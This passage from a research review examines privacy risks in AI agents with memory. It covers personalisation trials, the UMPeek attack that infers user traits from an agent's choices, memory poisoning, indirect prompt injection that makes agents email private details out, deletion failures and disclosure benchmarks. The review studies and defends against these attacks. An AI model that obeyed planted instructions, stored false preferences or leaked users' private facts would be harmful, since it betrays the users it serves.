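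*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, used bodily data openly and for the user's benefit. It compared two chatbots for managing stress over four weeks, with 30 people in each group. Both chatbots remembered past conversations, and one also had summaries of sleep, activity and heart rate from a ring the user wore. In the final questionnaire, 44% of the ring group praised the personalisation, compared with 14% of the other group. Stress scores fell by 14% in the ring group and 4% in the other, but the difference between the groups wasn't significant. The researchers didn't assign people at random, and the ring group started with slightly higher stress, so some of its improvement might have happened anyway.

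People in the ring group also wrote less in each session. They may have felt less need to explain themselves to a chatbot that already received about 160 measurements a day. If so, the amount people type would be a poor measure of how much they disclose to an agent with sensors.

### Google DeepMind's five-day trial

The fullest test of personalisation over several days is a randomised trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*. Everyone first completed a survey about their life, personality, values and goals, which took 26 minutes on average. They then talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, with topics such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three chatbots:

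- The control chatbot had no personal information and started afresh each day.
- The memory chatbot received a growing summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- The survey chatbot received a summary of the person's survey answers from the first day.

The analysis covered 992 people. About 10% of those who finished the first session dropped out, at similar rates in each group. Both personalised groups rated their chatbot as much more personal than the control group did, so a failure to notice the personalisation can't explain the results.

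Akbulut and colleagues registered their main outcomes in advance and corrected those results for the number of tests, but they didn't correct their exploratory results. Their statistical models had 71 terms in total, so even if none reflected a real effect, chance alone would produce three or four p-values below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

| Outcome | Personalised groups compared with control | Status |
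|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | No significant difference | Registered, corrected |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | No significant difference | Registered, corrected |
| Self-reported disclosure | No significant difference | Registered, corrected |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | No significant difference | Registered, corrected |
| Regret about sharing information | No significant difference | Registered, corrected |
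| Comfort asking human experts for advice | Higher in the survey group | Survived correction (0.030) |
| Willingness to act on advice after the first session | Lower in both groups | Exploratory (0.003 for memory, below 0.001 for survey) |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | Higher in the memory group | Exploratory (0.027) |
| Growth in disclosures counted from transcripts | Faster in the memory group | Exploratory (0.011) |

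Closeness rose over the five days in all three groups, and the rise remained significant after correction. On a seven-point scale, closeness over the whole period averaged 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the survey group. Given the margins of error, personalisation is unlikely to have raised average closeness by more than about a third of a point. People seem to have felt closer to the chatbot because they kept talking to it, regardless of what information it had about them.

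To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked people to list uses for a paperclip and offered a bonus for valid answers. An assistant gave them 20 suggestions, ten of which were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. On average, the personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group, but the trial could easily have missed an average difference of a third of a suggestion.

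The memory group did accept about half a suggestion more from the ten plausible ones. Everyone saw the same 20 suggestions, so better advice can't explain this. Memory may have made people more willing to take the assistant's ideas. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a sensible user should accept good suggestions and reject bad ones. The difference may also be due to chance, since the p-value of 0.027 is uncorrected.

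### An early drop in trust and a rise in disclosure

After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points out of 7 with memory and 0.39 with the survey profile. Willingness then rose in every group, and by the end the survey group had made up about half of its shortfall. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people resist a chatbot that appears to know them before they are familiar with it.

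This explanation doesn't fit the memory group, because its chatbot had no memories on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may be responsible. Both personalised chatbots had the same guidance on tailoring their replies, including the phrase "Because you know so much about the user", which the memory chatbot received even on the first day. The published control prompt also lacks the personalised prompt's line about matching the user's tone and not escalating emotions. Since the drop was almost as large with no personal data as with a full survey profile, the wording is a more likely cause than the data. Developers could easily test this by giving the control chatbot the same instructions.

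The results on disclosure matter more for privacy. People reported deeper and more intimate conversations as the days passed, with no difference between groups. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in each person's messages. The count rose in all groups, but about 60% faster with memory. Over the whole trial, the memory group averaged 3.34 disclosures and the control group 3.04, a difference that was just short of statistical significance after correction. The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences.

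If this finding holds up, a chatbot with memory would draw out more personal information without its users noticing any change. It would store what they said and might draw out still more the next day. On-device storage would keep that record from the vendor but wouldn't slow its growth. The absence of extra regret isn't very reassuring, because the researchers asked about it right after the last session, before anything could have gone wrong.

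Only one difference between groups remained significant after correction. The survey group ended the trial more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group did. Comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups but held steady in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with survey answers feels like a machine, while one that recalls past conversations feels more like a friend and so competes with human advisers. But comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot recalled nothing. The finding should be replicated before anyone designs an agent around it.

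### Five days and several years

By the fifth day, the memory chatbot had summaries of at most 80 minutes of conversation, all of it about relationships. Its instructions were to use what people had told it and not to speculate further. An agent like the one Shaikh and colleagues built instead infers new statements from whatever appears on the screen. Akbulut and colleagues note that email archives, browsing history and calendars might have different effects.

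If the memory group's extra growth in disclosure continued for a year of daily conversations, each conversation would by then contain about 35 more disclosures than the control group's. This growth must level off well before that, but five sessions are too few to show when. Closeness might also level off, or it might keep rising until personalisation begins to matter. In an earlier trial that Akbulut and colleagues describe, Kirk and colleagues found that memory made people more likely to see a chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, but didn't change their emotional health or how much they liked using it.

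A long relationship would also give an agent repeated chances to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted some participants after a month and found that 36–42% of the original shift in opinion remained. An agent that spoke to its user every day could repeat an argument before the effect faded.

An on-device assistant could also learn which arguments work on its user. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory system for repeated conversations with the same persona over several years. The system stores how each persuasive strategy turned out, what the persona conceded and why an approach succeeded. Such a record would probably help a persuader more than knowing someone's age or religion. None of the experiments with people gave a model this kind of record.

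All the experiments on persuasion assigned the model a side to argue. They show what an agent could do if a developer or advertiser directed it, but not how often an ordinary assistant would try. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* identifies this as a gap in the research, along with the narrow focus on public policy in the US and UK.

The experiments also measured only influence through words. An agent that acts for its user can also influence them by choosing what they see. The agents that Priyanshu and colleagues tested, for example, offered richer users more expensive options. Personal data may matter much more for this kind of influence. Knowing about a user's bonus does little to help an agent argue for a loft with a roof terrace, but it helps the agent decide how expensive a loft to show. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare the flats that people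 actually rent when the agent has a user model and when it doesn't, and ask them months later whether they would choose the same flat again.

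## Attacks on working agents: recovering and corrupting what they know

An AI agent that chooses which flats to pursue also reveals information about its user through those choices. If it turns down every building without a lift, a letting agent who has read none of the user's messages can still guess that the user has trouble with stairs. Gradient inversion requires a training update and membership inference requires access to a trained model, but this kind of guess requires only seeing the choices the AI agent makes in normal use.

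### How UMPeek infers a user model

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) turned such guesses into a systematic attack called UMPeek. The attacker is someone the agent is meant to deal with, such as a collaborator or a service provider, who can only make ordinary requests and watch what the agent recommends or does. The attacker has no access to the user's account or the stored records, and may not ask the agent what it remembers.

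The attack looks for choices that the request left open. Li and colleagues give this example:

1. The attacker asks for a restaurant recommendation without mentioning diet. The agent leaves out places that mainly serve meat and recommends vegetarian ones, so the attacker notes that the user may be vegetarian.
2. The attacker repeats the request. Another vegetarian recommendation makes a fluke less likely, but something about the restaurant request could still explain both answers.
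3. The attacker asks the agent to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. Vegetarian catering supports the explanation, while a meat-heavy menu would contradict it.

If the attacker had asked for meat, the menu would not be evidence about the user model, because the agent would be following the request. After each reply, the attacker picks the request that would best distinguish between the remaining explanations. The attacker accepts an explanation based on a recommendation only if a later choice supports it and none contradicts it. It also infers nothing beyond the choices themselves, so it draws no conclusions about the user's health or ethics from a vegetarian menu.

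A letting agent could do much the same by offering flats on different floors and then suggesting different places to meet. If the user's agent avoided stairs every time, the letting agent could conclude that the user needs step-free access, though not that the user has arthritis.

### What the attack recovered

Li and colleagues ran 16,323 test interactions on each of three memory systems, with up to 16 follow-up requests per interaction. They scored recovery with F1, comparing the attacker's claims with the relevant facts in the user model. If the user model held six such facts and the attacker made seven claims, four of them correct, the score would be about 0.62. UMPeek averaged 0.619, and the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.100.

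This comparison overstates UMPeek's advantage, because most of the earlier attacks have other aims, such as extracting stored text or hijacking the agent's tools, and the test rules gave them little they could use. Comparing UMPeek with weaker versions of itself is more informative. On a balanced subset of the tests, it scored 0.651 when it chose each question based on the earlier replies, 0.281 with a fixed list of about the same length, and 0.153 with no follow-up questions. A reply that looks harmless alone can therefore become revealing once the attacker has seen the agent handle another task. More than a third of UMPeek's claims on this subset were wrong, so a letting agent who relied on it would also act on false beliefs about applicants.

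The researchers then tried three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with at most three requests for each fact. UMPeek averaged 0.500, and the best rival attack averaged 0.180. In one case, a request for lesser-known places in Iceland produced suggestions suited to photographers, which revealed the user's interest in travel photography. The test covered only 20 facts per service, and on Google's service UMPeek's margin of error overlapped with those of other attacks. The researchers also chose facts they knew each service had stored, so 0.500 isn't the share of a user's history that is at risk.

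The last test used OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people host themselves. The researchers gave 50 OpenClaw agents the histories of invented users, then checked for 206 facts and found that the agents had kept only 28. They tested 25 of those facts, one per agent. In every case, the agent's first reply contained a choice that matched the fact, such as a recommendation for a scenic bike ride.

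These examples involve mild preferences, which are less sensitive than diagnoses or debts. It would also be odd for a landlord, unlike the user, to ask the agent for holiday ideas, and an agent that declined to plan trips for strangers would reveal less about its user.

### Whether local storage would help

UMPeek works through an agent's replies and never accesses the stored data directly, so moving that data to the user's phone shouldn't stop it. If the replies stay the same, the attacker learns the same things. Consistent with this, the attack worked on memory software that the researchers ran themselves, on cloud services and on a self-hosted assistant. But Li and colleagues did not compare local with remote storage, and the models, facts and question limits differed between tests, so the scores can't show whether location makes a difference.

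Where the agent runs and stores its data might still matter indirectly. A small model on a phone may make less use of the personal context it has and so reveal less, but a fuller local archive gives the agent more to reveal. A vendor that handles requests for many users could notice one letting agent sending the same odd questions to hundreds of assistants, whereas a single phone would have a record only of the questions sent to it.

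A website could similarly try to infer private facts that a browser agent picked up on other sites, such as which health provider holds the user's records. *AgentTell* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the site's own log of what the agent did there, with no access to the agent's context or the other sites' data.

### Limiting the questions and the audience

Li and colleagues tested three defences against UMPeek. The first checks whether each disclosure is appropriate before the agent replies. The second considers how the requester could use the reply. The third compares the agent's choice with the one it would have made without personal context, and withholds choices once the accumulated differences reveal too much about that context. The table shows the average recovery score and how useful the agent remained on four tests, which use different scales.

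| Defence | Recovery | Multiple choice | Everyday tasks | Using tools | Questions about past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each disclosure | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Consider the requester's use of the reply | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Withhold choices that reveal too much | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

When the agent checked each disclosure, the attacker could still recover about 65% as much as with no defence. When the agent considered how the requester would use the information, the figure was about 90%. Withholding choices worked best, but it made the agent less useful on all four tests than considering the requester's use did. This conflict is hard to avoid because the attacker learns from the same differences in behaviour that make a personal agent worth having. For example, an agent that helps its user by avoiding stairs also reveals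 that the user needs a lift.

A limit on the number of questions would block some inferences that depend on several tasks, but three requests were enough to infer many facts on the commercial services, and one was enough on OpenClaw. Even a limit of three would obstruct honest landlords, who often have good reason to ask more, and a dishonest landlord could evade it by writing under several names.

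Developers can also limit what the agent knows when it talks to a particular person. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes labelling each memory with its audience, the people who were present when the agent recorded it. If *V* is the set of people who can see the current conversation, a memory *m* may enter the prompt only if:

*V* ⊆ Audience(*m*)

If the user tells the agent about arthritis in private, the software keeps that memory out of every prompt for a conversation that includes the landlord, because the landlord wasn't present when the user shared it. If the software can't tell who is present, it includes only public information in the prompt. In 79 invented scenarios, the software never put a forbidden fact into a prompt. The rule already excludes such facts, so this result mainly shows that the software applied it correctly.

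The rule should also stop UMPeek from recovering those facts, because a model can't base a choice on information it never received. OpenClaw, by contrast, controls who may talk to the agent but serves everyone from one memory, according to Liu. The rule's drawback is that an agent negotiating with the landlord would no longer have the information about the stairs, and might accept a third-floor flat. The user would have to add the relevant fact to that conversation, which is extra work but lets them ask for step-free access without mentioning arthritis.

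### Asking for the stored text

Older attacks try to make an agent repeat what it has stored. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in 500 conversation histories, then tried to recover them with direct questions, indirect questions and fake developer commands. They recovered an average of 73% of the codes from Gemma 3 12B when its memory held the user's original messages, but 29% when it held only a summary of key facts, a drop of about 60%. The drop was the same for GPT-4o-mini. (Li and colleagues quote a drop of 64–76% from this study, but its current version gives the lower figure.) Summarising lowered Gemma's score on questions that required memory only slightly, from 57% to 52%.

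Random codes are unusually easy to lose in a summary, though. Gemma's recall of facts that survive rewording fell only from about 44% to 43%. A summary might therefore drop a door code but keep the fact that the user has arthritis. UMPeek recovers meaning rather than wording, so an agent that resists requests for stored text can still reveal the same facts through its choices.

### What deletion leaves behind

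Summaries also make information harder to delete. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe a user who tells her assistant a new door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate note of the code, and a week later it uses the summary to write a profile entry. If she deletes her message, the code can survive in all three records, as well as in the search index, unused pages of the database and last night's backup. The researchers also read the source code of mem0, an open-source memory system, and found that its delete function copies the old text into a history table.

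How much an attacker can recover depends on their access, but even one who can only question the agent may succeed. Chen and colleagues deleted the original messages and still recovered the planted code from the summaries in about 20% of cases. The rate fell to zero when they cleaned the summaries too. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), one direct question recovered a deleted fact in about two thirds of cases when the memory had several layers, and never when it had only one.

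An attacker who has the files can recover much more. Ameur and colleagues gave a simulated attacker every file and the current encryption keys, as if someone had stolen the laptop. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets. Search indexes often only mark an embedding as deleted, and *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that an attacker can reconstruct the content from what remains. This kind of theft matters more for on-device storage because a laptop is easier to steal than a server.

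Ameur and colleagues address this by encrypting each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model was reading when it wrote that memory. To forget the door code, the software destroys its ability to compute the key for that one message. The summary, note and profile entry then become unreadable, as do their backup copies, without anyone having to find them. The simulated thief recovered none of the 71 secrets. The method assumes that the thief never obtains an old copy of the master key, so backing up a device's keys along with its files would undo the protection.

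This method also erases memories that never contained the secret, just because the model had the deleted message in front of it. If a user deletes a fraction *p* of messages at random, a memory written from *f* messages survives with probability:

(1 − *p*)^*f*

With *p* = 1%, a memory written from 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving, compared with 96% for one written from four messages. In the tests, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked through four messages at a time. Working in smaller batches also gave better answers, so developers have little reason to use larger ones.

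Even if a message is completely erased, other records may still hold clues to what it said. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, each with a trail of ordinary messages that together imply it. After they deleted the message that stated the secret and everything derived from it, a model that read the trail could still work out 85–99% of the secrets. Letting a language model choose ten more messages to delete left 39–76% recoverable. The researchers designed every trail, so these figures don't show how often real secrets leave one. The user's arthritis would probably leave one, in pharmacy receipts, clinic appointments and complaints about opening jars. On a phone, the original messages may also remain in the messaging app, where the agent could read them and learn the fact again.

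Commercial assistants can also reveal information after users delete it. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, gave five assistants up to 83 details about invented people, deleted all the chats and memories, and waited 48 hours. Claude then revealed details in 2.1% of its replies, Gemini in 3.7%, Copilot in 10.4%, Replika in 15.4% and ChatGPT in 17.8%. The researchers couldn't see inside the systems, so they couldn't tell where the copies had survived. Users also have trouble deleting details that the assistants' memory pages don't list. Before deletion, specific questions revealed about 21 percentage points more of the details than those pages did. Local storage may have an advantage here because an independent auditor could inspect the files.

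### Planted memories

An attacker can also add to what an agent knows through memory poisoning, which involves putting text where the agent will read it and store it as a fact about its user. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that the user likes to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent with memory might store the false preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

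Poisoning can make a faithful agent act against its user, because the agent tries hard to follow what it takes to be the user's preferences. For example, a letting company could plant the false claim that the user prefers its flats, and the agent would then favour those flats while still trying to do what the user wants.

Yang and colleagues planted one instruction at the start of a series of tasks and tracked what happened in five memory systems. They used an agent built on GPT-5.6-Luna.

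| Memory system | What it stores | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks it changed | Runs with at least one changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full records | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Graphiti | Relations between things | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | Memory in several tiers | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
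| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

The memory systems rarely failed to store the instruction. They differed mostly in whether they retrieved it later, and even when they did, the agent usually didn't act on it. When another model refined the wording for each memory system, the share of runs with a changed task rose to 30–71%. The instruction also spread, because an agent that obeyed it could record its own action as a new memory, which then looked like an established habit.

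Years of ordinary records would give some protection. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the instruction changed at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. With Memora, though, it still changed at least one task in 45% of runs. A planted memory has many chances to change a task when an agent works for someone every day.

False facts about the user are also easy to plant in an assistant's memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used outside documents to introduce them, and assistants stored up to 99.8% of them with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. Text can affect what an assistant stores without being malicious. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in documents that happened to contain phrases such as "remember", Copilot stored 65% of the personal details, compared with 40% in ordinary conversation, apparently because it treated those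 phrases as commands from its user.

Defences are less developed than the attacks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing protections against hidden instructions only partly cover memory poisoning, and that storing and retrieving memories eagerly, which helps agents with long tasks, gives attackers more openings. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that filters on what an agent writes to memory become much less effective when the attack is subtler than a plainly false record. The audience rule stops a planted memory from spreading to new audiences, but the memory can still reach the user it was meant to deceive.

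Keeping a record of where each memory came from looks more promising. Ameur and colleagues' system links each memory to what the model was reading when it wrote that memory, and they suggest that these links could also help repair memory corrupted by a bad source. The software could then remove every memory derived from the false email about invoices, but only after someone noticed that the email was false.

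### Hidden instructions that send data out

An attacker who wants data immediately can bypass the agent's memory and hide an instruction in a message, web page or document, telling the agent to send the data out. This is called indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its user's requests and a stranger's text in the same stream, and may follow instructions in either. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the agent did what the attacker wanted within the same session in 21–25% of runs, before memory played any part.

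An attacker can steal more with such an instruction when the assistant has stored memories. Jarin and colleagues showed this with Gemini, the only one of the five assistants they studied that sent emails without further help. They used prompts that led it to email an outside recipient, and counted details that appeared in the email but not in the current conversation. Gemini included the requested detail in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 details leaked at least once, including a home address, a miscarriage and heavy drinking. It leaked only 10% of identifiers such as account numbers. The researchers call this a proof of concept, because they wrote the prompts themselves and assumed that an attacker could deliver similar ones.

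Local storage doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the agent is allowed to read the data and send messages. An on-device agent may be more exposed if it reads every incoming message, since anyone who knows the user's address can then send it text. A developer could block the part of the agent that reads strangers' messages from sending anything, or require the user's approval before the agent writes to a new recipient. Approval would stop the forwarded invoices if the user read the address, but it would do little about a landlord who is already a contact and asks for one more document.

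## Disclosure tests: do agents share personal facts appropriately?

An agent can reveal too much even when nobody is trying to trick it. When it writes an ordinary email for its user, it must choose which of hundreds of stored facts to include. Researchers test this choice by giving an agent facts about an invented user and an everyday task, then checking what it tells the recipient.

### From norms to labels

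*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025), a benchmark from Meta, tests for contextual integrity by labelling each fact separately for each task. For example, a user's income is needed in a message to a financial adviser but inappropriate in one that books a medical check-up. The user's high blood pressure has the opposite labels.

Each of the ten invented users has about 147 facts and 46 tasks. On average, a task needs 7 of the facts, while 84 are inappropriate and the other 56 or so have no label. The model being tested reads all the facts and writes the message, and a second model lists the facts that the message reveals. The benchmark then gives two scores:

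- The violation rate is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where they were inappropriate.
- Completeness is the average share of needed facts that the model included.

Either score alone would be easy to cheat, since a model could avoid violations by writing nothing or get a perfect completeness score by pasting in the whole profile. The table shows results for some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, with five attempts at each task.

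| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

A fact counts as revealed only if the message states its whole value, so the violation rates leave out hints and partial disclosures.

GPT-5 usually picked the right area of the user's life but not the right details. When writing to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14% of those that were inappropriate to share there. In another example from the benchmark, a message to a landlord about lease terms disclosed the suspension of the user's nursing licence.

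Violations also rose steadily as the researchers added inappropriate facts to GPT-5's memory, while completeness stayed the same. Years of records on a phone would presumably have a similar effect, since most of them are irrelevant to any one message. Stricter privacy instructions reduced violations, but the model left out more of the needed facts. Letting a Qwen3 model reason before answering worked better, reducing violations with almost no loss of completeness.

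### How rare leaks add up

GPT-5 had revealed only 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task. The figure rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the model attempted each task five times. If a fact has a probability *p* of leaking on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the probability that it leaks at least once in *n* occasions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1%, the fact has a 33% chance of leaking over 40 tasks and an 87% chance over 200.

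Real leaks are less regular than this. A violation rate of 9.6% over 40 tasks corresponds to a *p* of about 0.25%. At that rate, 200 attempts would expose about 40% of the facts, but Mireshghallah and colleagues measured 25.1%, probably because some facts leak repeatedly while others never do. A user would normally send only one of five drafts, so 9.6% is closer to everyday use. That is still about 14 of the user's 147 facts, or roughly one new inappropriate disclosure for every three messages.

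The same thing happens when agents have to find the facts themselves. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through 986 sequences of about six tasks each, using simulated email, calendars and notes. Depending on the model, the agents avoided privacy failures in 68–90% of single tasks but in only 13–53% of whole sequences. If the best model's 89.5% applied independently to each task, it would get through six tasks without a failure 51% of the time, close to the best sequence result. Somebody who watched this agent do one or two tasks would probably think it was careful. The researchers made the tasks harder than ordinary errands, for instance by putting private details in items the agent had to forward.

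### Newer agents in working applications

The newest models still leak personal facts in tests designed to provoke leaks. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks in which agents use working copies of applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. They tested 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. They counted a task as a leak if at least one protected fact reached someone who shouldn't have it.

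| Agent software | Model | Tasks completed | Leaked on the first run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 33% | 46% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 44% | 58% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 37% | 48% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 45% | 54% |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K3 | 98% | 88% | 97% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 94% | 98% |

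These rates don't reflect everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had already leaked. They also worded the requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that the recipient could understand without other documents. The comparisons between agents are more informative. Nearly all the agents completed tasks well, but their leak rates differed by a factor of almost three. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so the surrounding software matters as well as the model.

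Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in five runs on 46% of tasks. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been 86%. Leaks therefore tend to recur in the same situations, and developers could find many of them by testing those situations before release.

The agents were better at protecting facts that look sensitive than facts that don't. On average, they leaked 17% of the protected credit-card details and 29% of the US Social Security numbers, compared with 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. An agent that behaves this way would probably keep its user's card number from a landlord, but might mention that the user will be away visiting a parent in January.

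### Helpful answers without leaks

An agent that knows nothing about its user has little to leak, but it also can't help much. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for agent memory from the Canadian research institute Mila and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. It compares the same agent with different memory systems. In its disclosure test, an agent built on GPT-5.6-Luna wrote 729 emails and chat messages. Another model rated how helpful each one was and judged whether it revealed anything inappropriate.

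One of the systems, MilaMem, retrieves up to ten stored items for each task. The researchers tested it with and without governed recall, in which a separate language model checks each retrieved item before the agent sees it. That model lets a sensitive item through only if the task clearly needs it and the recipient should have it. In unclear cases, it withholds the item.

| What the agent could see | Helpful, no leak | Helpful, but leaked | Not helpful |
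|---|---|---|---|
| No stored facts | 33.2% | 0.7% | 66.1% |
| All the facts | 29.1% | 65.6% | 5.3% |
| Facts retrieved by MilaMem | 30.9% | 44.0% | 25.1% |
| The same, with governed recall | 46.0% | 24.1% | 29.9% |

By the strictest measure, an agent with no memory did slightly better than one that could see all the facts. Governed recall did best, but its overall helpfulness was 70.1%, compared with 94.7% for the agent that saw all the facts. Most of that gap comes from MilaMem's retrieval, because helpfulness was only 74.9% even without the check. Adding the check lowered helpfulness by less than five points and reduced the share of tasks with a leak from 58% to 32%. Combining the check with a system that retrieves more of the needed facts might give better results than any in the table.

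Whether governed recall is worthwhile depends on how much a leak matters. Suppose each helpful answer is worth 1 and each task with a leak costs *c*. If leaks in unhelpful answers count too, the average value per 100 tasks is:

- 94.7 − 69.0*c* when the agent sees all the facts
- 70.1 − 31.8*c* with governed recall
- 33.9 − 2.9*c* with no memory

Governed recall gives the best result when *c* is between about 0.66 and 1.25. If leaks are less harmful than that, the user is better off letting the agent see everything, and if they are more harmful, the user is better off with no memory. Many people would surely give up more than one or two helpful emails to keep a diagnosis from an employer. This filter isn't good enough for facts like that, so the agent should leave them out of its working memory unless the user adds them.

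The filter also helped more with healthcare messages, where it cut the share with a leak from 62% to 28%, than with messages to friends, where the share fell only from 70% to 54%. Norms among friends may be harder for a model to judge because they depend on who already knows what. The filter used GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, so a newer one might do better.

Staab and colleagues tried a more elaborate defence. Before the agent acts, their system traces the source of each fact and assesses what the recipient already knows and could infer from the message. It then sends a trimmed version, blocks the message or asks the user. This could catch cases where a landlord learns of an illness from two messages that each look harmless. Across six models, the system raised the share of completed sequences without a detected violation by 22–55 percentage points, whereas a simple privacy instruction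 changed the pass rate on single tasks by at most 3.2 points. Letting the system ask questions helped it complete more permitted tasks but gave the user more decisions to make. The extra planning would presumably also be slow on a phone.

### Small models leak more

On-device agents depend on small models, and in a hybrid system the small model may also choose which facts go to the cloud model.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) compared large and small models on 200 scenarios in which an agent reads a user's files and memories, then writes a message or takes another action. They counted responses that leaked something sensitive and responses that omitted something the task needed. They also trained the small models to do better.

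| Model | Leaked | Omitted something needed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 18% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34% | 11% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 41% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 41% | 49% | 28% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56% | 53% | 19% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, trained | 29% | 51% | 33% |

As in AgentCIScope, the researchers had chosen scenarios in which models leaked information, so the rates are high for every model. The untrained small models were worse in both respects. They often told the recipient something sensitive while leaving out something the recipient needed, so they weren't giving up privacy to be more useful.

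Tamber and colleagues trained the small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better responses. Each model wrote four responses to each scenario, and a judge compared them in pairs. The judge was a copy of the same small model, but it could read what people had said about two other responses to the same scenario. These notes let the small models improve without a stronger model to teach them. After training, Nemotron gave a response with no leaks or omissions 33% of the time, close to the 37% of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model. But it still omitted something in half of its responses. In a variant, the researchers trained the judge on people's preferences and leak labels but not on their omission labels. Leaks fell by a similar amount, but omissions rose to around 60%, because the models had learned to withhold more.

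### Training a model to share and withhold

*It Takes Two* (2026), from researchers at the South Korean university KAIST, describes a way to train a model in both sharing and withholding facts at once. Each training task comes with a list of facts to share and a list to withhold. The model writes explanations of why each fact is on its list. Two copies of the model then act as teachers, one given the explanations for sharing and the other given those for withholding. The researchers train the model, without the explanations, to produce word probabilities close to those of both copies.

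If π is the trained model and *D* measures how far its word probabilities are from a teacher's, training minimises:

λ*D*(π, πshare) + (1 − λ)*D*(π, πwithhold)

The number λ sets the balance between the goals. When λ is ½, the ideal probabilities come from multiplying the two teachers' probabilities for each word, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The table applies this rule to whole phrases, with invented probabilities for how an agent might continue "I'm looking for a flat with".

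| Continuation | Sharing teacher | Withholding teacher | Training target | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "step-free access" | 50% | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| "no stairs because of my arthritis" | 40% | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| Anything else | 10% | 48% | 27% | 29% |

The target favours continuations that are likely under both teachers. The agent becomes more likely to mention step-free access, and about half as likely to mention arthritis as it would be with a simple average.

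The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which could fit on a phone, this way and tested it on CIMemories. After 48 tasks, its violation rate was below 5%, compared with about 26% for the untrained model and 21% for one trained with reinforcement learning. The paper gives no completeness score for this test, so some of the improvement could come from saying less. The untrained model's 26% is also surprisingly low compared with the 69% that Mireshghallah and colleagues measured for a Qwen3 model eight times larger, so the two set-ups probably differed.

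Other tests in the paper measured both goals. After training, the model included every needed fact and no inappropriate one in 55% of its responses to held-out tasks similar to the training data, up from 36%. It included every needed fact in 64% of responses, compared with 66% before, so it hadn't simply learned to withhold information. On PrivacyLens, an older test in which agents act on what they find with their tools, the leak rate fell from 57% to 47%. The training therefore carries over to unfamiliar tasks, but the model still leaks information in almost half of them and is far from safe.

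### Training that damages privacy

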